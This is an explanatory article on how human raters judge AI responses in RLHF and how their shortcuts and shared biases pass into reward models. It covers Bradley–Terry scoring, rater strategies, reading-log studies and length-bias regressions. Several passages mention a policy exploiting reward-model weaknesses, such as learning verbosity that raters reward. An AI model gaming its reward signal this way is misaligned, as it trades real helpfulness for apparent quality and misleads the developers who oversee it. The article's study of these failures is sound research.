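# How human raters judge AI responses differently, and what reward models learn from the mixture

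## Preference labels, reward models and two kinds of noise

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person judged better. AI developers collect these labels to teach language models qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method built on these labels, became standard after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

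Raters judge AI responses in different ways. Some go by memory, some check the claims, and some go by length, tone or a first impression. The developer usually pools all their choices and trains one reward model on them. Some of the raters' mistakes then average out. Others correlate with features of the text closely enough for the reward model to learn them, and a language model trained with that reward model can exploit them.

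### From the rater's screen to the trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that already follows instructions, usually because the developer has trained it on example answers written by people. The developer generates two responses to one prompt and shows both to a rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to verify. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

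Raters often enter more information than training uses. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an early Anthropic screen with an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Other screens have five points, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, like others, reduced the rating to a single bit before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. The dataset labels the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the response was judged better than the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences, and the rater could have chosen it for any of these reasons.

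From many such labels the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

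Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equivalently, the score gap, $r_A - r_B$, equals the log odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's). A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

Training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. It does so by minimising a loss, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives in its usual form for one labelled pair:

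$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is larger when the reward model gave the rater's choice a lower probability. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. At that gap, each label for A contributes a gradient of 0.27 that raises the gap, and each label for B contributes a gradient of 0.73 that lowers it, so the two balance when 73 labels in 100 favour A. For a single pair, the fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the raters' vote share.

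In the last step, the developer trains the language model itself, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm maximises the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It is derived using the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it shares the formula's assumptions.

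### The assumption inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by assuming that a rater perceives the true score of each response plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices follow the formula exactly. Applying the formula to pooled labels assumes that all raters share the same scale and the same typical size of error, and that the error doesn't depend on what the responses are like. Liu and colleagues call this homogeneous feedback, and point out that real datasets violate the assumption because raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

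Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk from the course that accompanies the textbook, doubts even that preferences fit on a single scale. They drift during labelling and depend on how someone frames the question. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Developers can tolerate some of this, since a score that predicts most choices is useful even if no rater judges by one. The more serious problem is that a standard reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the rater. When raters' habits produce a regular pattern in the labels, the model can only fit that pattern by adjusting the score it gives the text.

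### Random and structured noise

Label errors are random noise when they do not depend on any feature of the responses, as with a misclick, and structured noise when they do, as when raters pick the longer response whether or not it is better.

Random errors are as likely to favour a feature, such as length, as to count against it, so averaging over thousands of labels cancels them out. This works even when each pair has only one label, because the reward model averages over all the pairs that share a feature. Structured errors remain after averaging because they favour the same feature each time. If raters are biased towards long responses, every new batch of labels has the same bias, and collecting ten times as many labels makes the reward model's estimate more precise but leaves the bias in place.

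Random noise still weakens the signal. If half the labels in the example above were coin flips, A's share of the vote would fall from 73% to 62%, and the fitted gap would fall from 1 to 0.47. A would still come out ahead, but it would take more labels to detect the difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the effect on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Accuracy was 84.3% after training on clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2%, which is close to chance, when all of them were. The paper also tests what it calls systematic shift and finds almost no harm, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. However, those shifts move a grade up or down the rating scale with equal chance, so the result doesn't show that structured noise is harmless.

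It is harder to say how much of the noise in real datasets is structured. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise rates for public preference datasets and finds that noise is pervasive regardless of where the labels came from. It also argues that noise varies between examples, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. More random labels on hard prompts would mainly shrink the score gaps on those prompts. Errors do lasting damage when they also favour a visible feature of the text, because a reward model can memorise that pattern and the policy can then earn reward by reproducing it.

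Having raters work independently does little to remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters who label under stress. If the effects of stress scatter around a stable preference, they act like extra random noise, but if stress persistently moves judgments in one direction, the shift survives aggregation even when the raters' states are unrelated. When many raters share the shift, they also agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement lets the bad labels through. The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit but has no measurements of stressed raters. This step of the argument is arithmetic, however, and applies equally to any habit that raters share, such as a preference for longer responses.

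### Four reasons for two raters to disagree

Disagreement between raters is often the first sign of trouble that a developer sees, but not all of it is error. In a made-up example, someone in Denver asks why pasta takes longer to cook there. Response A explains in two sentences that the air pressure is lower, so water boils at about 95 °C instead of 100 °C and the pasta cooks more slowly. Response B gives the same explanation at three times the length and adds some useful cooking tips, but it wrongly gives the boiling point as 85 °C. Most raters choose A, and one chooses B.

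That rater may want something different. Someone who noticed the wrong figure could still think a cook needs the tips more than the number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more generally that a detailed answer may suit one user but be too verbose for another, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

Or the rater may care about accuracy as much as the other raters do but use a different method to judge the response. The majority looked up the boiling point, while this rater went by how thorough the response seemed and never checked the figure.

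The raters may also differ in knowledge. Both may try to judge the figure from memory, but only one may know enough about altitude and boiling to see that 85 °C is too low.

Finally, the rater may have been tired or distracted. Perhaps this was the last comparison of a long evening, the rater didn't read the line with the figure, and they would have chosen A the next morning.

All four stories produce the same entry in the dataset, with B chosen and A rejected. With more information, a developer can tell some of them apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement and splits its error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater and the passing circumstances of the session. It also allows for tasks in which the true answer differs from rater to rater. In the paper's example, two people label the same factual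 claims twice. On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one person is right both times and the other is wrong both times, a stable difference which the paper attributes to medical expertise. On a claim about Venus, one person answers correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, which points to fatigue or distraction. When the researchers fitted this model to a real dataset, in which several people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence for every component.

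Repeating an item therefore helps identify the tired rater. It does not distinguish the other three from one another, since a rater with unusual preferences, one who judges by length and one who doesn't know the physics may each choose B again. The framework of Chew and colleagues also groups expertise and careless habits together as lasting traits of the person. For preference labels, the two are worth separating, because an expert in a hurry can also judge by length.

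Two of the four reasons, tiredness and ignorance, can produce either kind of noise. Tired raters produce random noise when they slip, and structured noise when they default to the longer response. Raters who cannot judge the content produce random noise if they guess blindly, and structured noise if they trust a confident tone. Judging by the look of a response is the clearest source of structured noise, because the look is a feature of the text that the reward model can also detect. Different wishes are not errors, but pooling them raises the question of whose wishes the reward model should represent.

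### The place of human labels in 2026

Human preference labels are a smaller part of training than they were when InstructGPT was trained. Developers increasingly use programs to check answers where possible. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the typical cases, since a known solution can be used to determine whether a response is correct. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning based on such checkable rewards, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction.

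For open-ended tasks, AI judges now do much of the work human raters used to do, often by scoring responses against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers document the practice only in part. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped the conventional reward model, which returns only a number, and trained the language model itself to act as judge. They report needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

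Other developers still pay for comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists preference selection among the tasks its crowd workers do. According to Lambert, academic work shows that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data, but the leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows exactly how they mix human and synthetic data.

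Lambert lists biases that pass easily from preference data into the final model, including verbosity, formatting habits, agreement with the user, and undue weight on how a response begins. One argument for human labels, summarized in the publisher Manning's outline of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data, is that they are noisy but not very biased. That may be fair relative to AI judges, which can repeat one model's quirks across a whole dataset, but it understates the bias in human labels themselves.

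Developers also reuse preference labels well beyond the projects that collected them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains a judge that reasons in writing before it scores, and rewards it for matching preference rankings from HelpSteer3 and Arena, two public collections of human comparisons, along with some synthetic safety data. Where raters in those collections took a shortcut, the training therefore treats the preference they gave as correct. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data mixture for another model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no new labels and instead runs its RLHF stage with another team's released reward model, adding a length penalty to the score.

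## Observing how raters reach a verdict

To find out whether a rater in the pasta example looked up the boiling point, relied on memory or judged by length, a developer has to watch raters at work or collect more than the label from them. Earlier psychological research on how people choose a strategy gives some idea of what to look for.

### Effort and accuracy

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) measures the effort of a choice by counting its elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. Suppose a rater scores two responses on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. In the thorough strategy, called weighted additive, the rater multiplies each score by the importance of that quality, adds up the results for each response and picks the one with the higher total. That takes 23 steps (8 readings, 8 multiplications,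 6 additions and 1 comparison). In a lexicographic strategy, the rater picks the response that scores higher on the most important quality, which takes 3 steps (2 readings and 1 comparison).

The researchers simulated ten strategies on many kinds of choice. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as the thorough strategy with much less effort, but none did well on every kind of choice. Under a time limit, several shortcuts were more accurate than the thorough strategy, perhaps because a short procedure is further along when time runs out. Two further studies tracked which information people looked at and found that they adapted to time pressure and to the options in front of them, much in the ways that had worked best in the simulation. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) developed this into a general account of how people balance effort against accuracy. On this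 account, the same rater may check one pair carefully and skim the next, so labeling someone "a checker" after watching a few comparisons can be misleading.

These simulations supplied the value of every option, but raters have to find out for themselves how accurate a response is. This can take longer than all the other steps together. A rater may therefore sincerely believe that accuracy matters most and still judge the response by its clarity, because clarity is visible.

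Survey researchers studied a related habit, satisficing, which means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, to examine whether people settle for satisfactory answers when the best answer would take too much thought or motivation. In the mild form, people think about the question, but incompletely or with a bias. In the strong form, they don't think about it at all and might give the same answer many times in a row.

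The strong form isn't necessarily worse for a reward model. A rater who always clicks on the left response adds only random noise, provided the screen shuffles the positions. A rater who reads only the openings and picks the better-sounding one makes more effort but adds structured noise, because those choices consistently favor responses with good openings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that some raters have no opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the task.

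Low effort is still common in crowdsourced language data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. It disregarded 23 of 41 crowdworkers, citing inattention and poor annotations.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes the idea, suggested by satisficing, that shortcuts generally trade accuracy for ease. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using less information, computation and time can make judgments more accurate. A complicated rule tuned to limited experience also fits coincidences that won't recur, most of which a simple rule ignores. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, conclude that the only way to know how well a shortcut works is to measure it.

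Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, trained neural networks on realistic tasks written by a language model. Across 15 experiments, these networks predicted people's responses better than several established models of cognition. This result fits the idea that human judgment is adapted to everyday problems, but the networks contain no hand-written rules of thumb, so it isn't evidence for any particular one.

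A shortcut's usefulness to raters depends on how often it picks the better response among the pairs they actually see. Length may be a reasonable guide when it reflects how much care went into an answer. But training changes the pairs. Once a policy has learned to write at length because raters rewarded it, length is a much weaker sign of care, and a rater who keeps relying on it will make more mistakes.

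### Five strategies

The quickest way to judge by content is to read the start of each response and go with the first impression. This takes seconds and works when one response is off-topic, refuses a harmless request or gets the answer wrong in its first sentence. But it misses errors, corrections and caveats that come late. In the pasta example, both responses open with the same correct explanation, so the rater would choose the opening that reads better and might never reach the wrong figure of 85 °C. This strategy would also give undue weight to how a response begins, which is one of the biases on Lambert's list.

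A rater who reads everything can judge the claims by recall, which takes almost no time beyond the reading. Recall is reliable for common knowledge and in the rater's own field. It fails when the rater's memory is missing or out of date. Someone who last followed South African politics in 2016 could mark "Jacob Zuma" as correct and "Cyril Ramaphosa" as wrong for the country's current president. Recall also fails when something comes to mind easily for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) describes a classic experiment in which people guessed whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. More than 70% wrongly chose words that begin with K, because those are easier to think of.

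When many raters share a misconception, they make the same error, and a reward model can learn it. One precaution against gaps in raters' knowledge is to let them skip prompts. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), participants could skip up to 15 of 45 prompts if they felt they lacked the background to judge. This helps when raters recognize the gap, but someone who confidently misremembers a boiling point won't skip the question.

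Checking can correct such a memory. The rater looks up the boiling point, repeats a calculation or runs the code. This often takes minutes, and it gives the right answer when the claim is definite and the source or test is good. Raters typically go wrong by checking too little or checking the wrong thing. They may verify the easiest claim and trust the rest, as programmers do when they accept code that passes a few simple tests. The source can also be wrong. Even when a check establishes the facts, the rater must still decide how much they should count in the comparison. Some developers plan for raters to use outside help. For example, the annotator guideline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that builds open reward models, had passages on web search and the use of language models.

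Deciding on one surface cue is the lexicographic strategy applied to something visible. It takes a second or two, since a rater can see which response is longer or has more headings without reading either. The verdict is right when the better response is also the one the cue favors, and the errors all favor the same cue. In the pasta example, a rater who likes long answers would choose the wrong response, while one who likes short answers would choose the right one for a reason unrelated to physics, so a correct label doesn't prove that the rater's method was sound. Experiments that vary one cue at a time can measure how much each cue sways raters.

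Finally, a rater can paste the prompt and both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict, usually in less than a minute. The developer then pays human rates for AI labels. Asking a chatbot for the boiling point and then deciding is instead a form of checking. On factual questions, a copied verdict may well be better than the rater's own, and a leading chatbot would very likely catch the 85 °C. But raters who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes and preferences, so their errors are structured.

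When a rater copies a model's verdict on a matter of taste, the label may have little to do with the rater's own preference. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers asked chatbots about subjects they had heard of but didn't know well, then chose between the answers. Given the text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted their choices 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so a worker who had let it decide would have submitted quite different labels.

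### How many raters use chatbots

The best recent evidence on chatbot use concerns written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them. These figures count researchers who noticed at least one case, not workers who use chatbots. For the share of workers, the paper cites a 2023 estimate of 30–40% and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdworking site, admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

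Applying these rates to preference labels is risky. Choosing A or B takes one click, so workers have less to gain from AI help than when writing a paragraph, but they are also harder to catch if they use it. Among researchers who noticed AI answers, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. A click has no writing style, and a rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot may take longer than one who skims them. Some researchers disable copying and pasting, which makes it harder to give a comparison to a chatbot, but a rater can still photograph the screen.

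AI assistance changes people's answers even when it is provided openly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators produced over 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, some of them after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment doesn't measure how often raters seek them out. It does show that a rater who consults a chatbot only for a second opinion may end up adopting its answers.

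### What raters read and what they skip

A developer needs evidence of how a rater worked to tell which strategy the rater used. For each strategy, the table lists the signs it would probably leave and something else that would produce the same signs.

| Strategy | Likely signs | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | Short reading time, endings unread | A careful rater with an easy pair |
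| Recall | Full reading, perhaps a pause at the claim, no search | A guess |
| Checking | A search, a calculation or a test run before the choice | Asking a chatbot for the verdict |
| Surface cue | A glance at both responses, hardly any reading | A first impression |
| Chatbot | Copied text, then time away from the page | Checking, or a coffee break |

The fullest record so far of how raters read is PreferRead, a public dataset presented in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,000 pairs of responses from the "helpful" part of a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, leaving out the longest items. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific to judge ten pairs each, so three people judged every pair. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time while software logged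 how long the cursor stayed on each word. The researchers counted a word as read after 160 milliseconds, and a whole section (the prompt or one of the responses) after one second.

In 54% of trials, participants went back to a section they had already left. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the prompt in 26.1% and the rejected response in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which the researchers interpret as a final confirmation before submitting. Most participants re-read in some trials but not others. They didn't re-read more when the two responses had similar content.

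By the researchers' count, participants also skipped an average of 21.7 words in the rejected response and 15.6 in the chosen one. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. Overall, they covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Readers pass over words like "a" and "the" too quickly for them to be counted as read, so 55% coverage doesn't mean that participants missed nearly half the content.

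The researchers suspect that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it, which is sensible if the opening is bad enough to decide the comparison. But the same pattern would appear if people formed a weak preference early and didn't read enough of the other response to change their minds. Either way, they could miss a wrong figure in the last line of a preferred response, or a useful correction in the last line of a rejected one. The mouse data can't distinguish an efficient decision from a premature one, because nobody measured which response in each pair was better.

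### Reading habits and agreement

De Langis and colleagues could measure agreement, which was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25, and participants matched the original dataset's label 59% of the time. People who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have looped, meaning they went back and forth between the two responses, which happened in 17.7% of trials. Those who disagreed also moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 moves against 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Both groups covered about the same share of the words, 57% for those who disagreed and 58% for those who agreed.

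The tests compare agreeing and disagreeing raters across all pairs without allowing for how hard each pair was, so they don't show that raters should re-read more and dither less. A close call could make raters slow down and loop, and also make them disagree, without the slowing or looping causing the disagreement. The differences in speed and path length are also too small to be much use for judging any one label.

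Raters can also agree and be wrong, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's argument about shared biases implies. If all three raters of a pair skip the last paragraph, they can agree perfectly and all miss the same mistake. This is a problem for the researchers' interpretation of the word coverage result as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality.

Participants also had little incentive to check claims. The two responses totaled about 270 words, which takes roughly a minute and a half to read at these speeds. Participants earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so anyone who spent two minutes looking up one claim would have more than doubled their time on that pair for no extra pay. On an ordinary screen, where people can read faster, checking would take even longer relative to reading.

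### Eyes, mice and what they miss

Revealing text with a mouse is an unnatural way to read, and 7 of the 68 people who answered a survey after the pilot complained about it, mainly because it slowed them down. Chang and colleagues instead left the text visible and recorded mouse movements and, through a webcam, eye movements. They kept data from 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some read a response steadily to the end, others read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read it. On average, the workers focused most on the early part.

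These differences may understate how much raters vary. The researchers began with 83 workers and screened them partly by how much of the text they had looked at, then removed 24 after reading their required summaries. De Langis and colleagues likewise dropped the 1.9% of trials in which participants read less than a tenth of the words. Such screening makes sense for a reading study, but it removes the inattentive raters a developer would most want to know about.

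An ordinary mouse log is easy to collect, but it doesn't reliably show what people are reading when responses are short. In Chang and colleagues' data, mouse movements followed eye movements closely on medium and long responses, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. Webcam eye tracking is less precise than laboratory equipment and requires calibration and consent. Still, a model that used both signals predicted which response a worker would choose with 64% accuracy, against 55% for a model that used only the text. The signals helped partly because people tended to read further in a response they liked.

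In a laboratory study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they compared responses. The participants' eyes never rested on about half of the words, and they spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses than on preferred ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that people spend longer on what they like, but both could be true if people read further into a good response and read it more fluently. The labels also differ, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took "rejected" from the original dataset and not from their participants' choices.

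Time spent on a passage has no fixed meaning. In one PreferRead item, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other drifts into remarks about mayonnaise and its use as a weapon. One participant lingered on the line about the weapon and then chose that response. We can't tell from the log whether this person was amused, confused or looking for the point, or whether someone who paused at "85 °C" was trying to remember the right figure or looking at their phone.

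### Asking raters for their reasons

One way to learn how raters reach a verdict is to ask them. After each choice, participants in PreferRead picked a reason from a menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. A menu like this records what raters liked about a response, but not how they judged it. A rater might pick "more accurate" because they looked something up, remembered it, or liked the confident tone. A rater who judges by length can sincerely pick "more helpful".

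Written explanations contain more detail but may not describe the actual decision. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from earlier research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice. Fifty people on Prolific judged 20 pairs each. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Some praised the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, but then called the swapped-in response "specific and accurate", although it confuses Lucifer with a planet.

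This result is limited because the page showed only one response, without its letter, so people had to remember the text to notice a swap. Some may have noticed and said nothing, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations still fitted the response that the person had originally chosen, so people may often have had a reason when they chose. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of such a reason, since people can produce one for a choice they never made.

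Think-aloud studies try to get around this by having people say what they are thinking while they work. For the pasta question, a rater might say "I think water boils at about 95 degrees up there" or "let me look that up", and the first would look the same as a guess in a mouse log. Because raters speak before choosing, they have less opportunity to invent a justification afterwards. But a first impression may form too quickly to put into words, and few people would say aloud that they are picking the longer response. Speaking also slows people down, and an audience may make them more careful than when they work alone. The method is better for discovering which strategies exist than for estimating how common they are.

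Search logs record what raters did without relying on what they say about it. If the task page has its own search box, the developer can see whether the rater searched for the boiling point at altitude, which page they opened, and whether they did so before or after choosing a response. The log doesn't include searches on another device or anything the rater already knew, and it doesn't show whether the rater understood or believed what they found. Keystroke logs are less useful here because choosing a response requires no typing. They do help when raters must write an explanation, since a long text that appears all at once was probably pasted.

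It is better to record time on the page and time away from it separately. Someone who studies attention may subtract time away as a distraction, but for preference labels that would remove the minutes in which a rater checks a fact or asks a chatbot, making a careful rater look hasty.

### Low-effort traces before preference labels

*Cascading Biases* is an earlier attempt to measure shortcuts from logs and trace them into a trained model. Malaviya and colleagues had 73 crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and write multiple-choice questions about them, instead of comparing responses. They asked for hard questions that nobody could answer without reading the passage. They collected 1,225 questions and logged keystrokes and working time, excluding time away from the screen.

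They then measured signs of low effort for every writer. These included spending little time, writing short questions, copying wording from the passage, reusing the same phrasing across questions, and listing the correct answer first, presumably because the writer already had it in mind. None of these signs proves that a writer took a shortcut on a particular question, so the researchers averaged each sign over all of a writer's work. They also combined the signs into a single score.

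To find out whether the traces reflected a way of thinking, the researchers gave 49 of the writers cognitive reflection tests, which use problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The traces had what the paper calls medium correlations with the test scores, and the combined score had the highest correlation. The researchers also checked whether low effort depended on circumstances, but found no significant link with the length of the passage or with how many questions the writer had already done. This counts against hard passages or fatigue as a simple explanation for the shortcuts.

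Models also tended to be less accurate when trained on questions from writers who scored high on these traces. The researchers trained a model on questions from the third of writers who scored highest on a given trace and tested it on everyone else's questions. For comparison, they trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. With the combined score, accuracy was 83.4% after training on the low-effort writers and 86.9% after training on the random ones. Accuracy was also lower for five of the six individual traces and about equal for the sixth, repeated phrasing. The gaps are at most a few percentage points, and the training sets had only about 330 to 415 questions each.

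Only part of this applies to collecting preference labels. Question writers put their habits directly into the text the model learns from, whereas raters only choose between existing texts, so copied wording and repeated phrasing have no equivalent in their work. Working time can be measured for both, and training on the fastest writers' questions lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. But time and typing effort were also the weakest indicators of whether a writer's questions were easy to solve by shortcuts, such as using only the first and last sentences of the passage. A developer who filters raters by speed alone may therefore keep many of the shortcuts that a model could learn.

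## Measuring how far length and tone decide the verdict

Raters' explanations and reading logs give only hints of why they chose a response. Length, formatting and tone are easier to study, because a developer can measure them in every pair of responses and compare them with raters' choices. But the results are easy to misread, because longer answers are often better.

### Longer answers are often better

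Suppose one answer to the pasta question only explains the low boiling point, while another also says how many extra minutes to allow. A rater who cares only about usefulness picks the second answer, which is longer. Over thousands of such pairs, this rater's choices look much the same as those of a rater who always picks the longer text.

*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) examines student answers that people had scored. Length correlated with the coherence score at 0.34, and adjusting for seventeen measured properties of the text made no difference. Raters may have been impressed by length. But length also correlated weakly with factual correctness, and that correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.16 after the adjustment, probably because longer answers covered more items on the checklist of facts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which concerns answers to clinical cases, longer responses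 tended to win pairwise comparisons but did not do better on the criteria most important for safety. A correlation between length and choice looks the same whether raters favor length itself or longer answers are better, so a developer needs either a separate measure of quality or a way to change the length without changing the quality.

### Win rates by length difference

The simplest measurement sorts pairs by the difference in length and counts how often the longer response won. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) did this in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair. The longer response had a slight advantage, which grew with the difference in length but shrank once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that the longest responses often contained gibberish, because the models were weak in these languages. If so, the pattern reflects the quality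 of the responses as well as raters' preferences about length.

This kind of count is useful for screening. A strong advantage for longer responses gives a developer reason to investigate, but the count can't separate a bias from a sensible preference for complete answers. A weak advantage is also hard to interpret. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that the chosen text in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied the pairs for PreferRead, was on average only 2.87 words longer than the rejected text. Positive sentiment and polite phrases had almost no correlation with being chosen (0.017 and −0.007).

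Most of the pairs differed very little in length, so these raters had few opportunities to choose by it. The small average difference therefore doesn't show that they ignored length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the two responses differ, from the preferences its raters express. An average near zero can also come from large differences that cancel out. If the chosen response were 53 words longer in half the pairs and 47 words shorter in the other half, the average difference would be 3 words.

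The tone figures have another weakness. In Oprea and Bâra's sample, both columns show whole dialogues that are identical up to the last reply. Subtracting one word count from the other removes this shared text, but if the sentiment scores include it, the two sides will look more alike than the replies are.

### Regression with quality held fixed

A regression can compare pairs that differ in length but are similar in other ways. In its simplest form, it extends the Bradley–Terry model:

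$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ chosen})}{P(B\text{ chosen})} = \beta\,\Delta\text{length} + \gamma\,\Delta\text{quality}$$

Here Δ means A's value minus B's. The coefficient β estimates how much length changes the log odds when the two responses have equal measured quality. If longer responses win only because they are better, and the quality measure is good, β will be close to zero.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, ran regressions of this kind on two collections of answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by researchers, making a response longer by one standard deviation of the length difference lowered its chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by PhD annotators, the same change raised it by 21.4 points.

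Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the data collection and the responses may all have contributed to this contrast. Differences between the two regressions could also have contributed. The SciArena regression gives each of the 23 models its own baseline, so a model that writes long and excellent answers doesn't inflate the effect of length. ResearchQA compares only two models, and its regression has no such baselines. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, some of its advantage would look like an effect of length.

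The control for quality is also rough. The researchers measured how much of each response's content was missing from the other response, but not whether that content was true. In the pasta example, the wrong figure of 85 °C could count as extra content. A regression can only control for what someone has measured, and accuracy takes a lot of work to measure.

In the same regressions, with length held fixed, raters in both collections preferred responses that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. In ResearchQA, they also penalised responses whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. At least some of these raters must have checked more than whether a response had citations.

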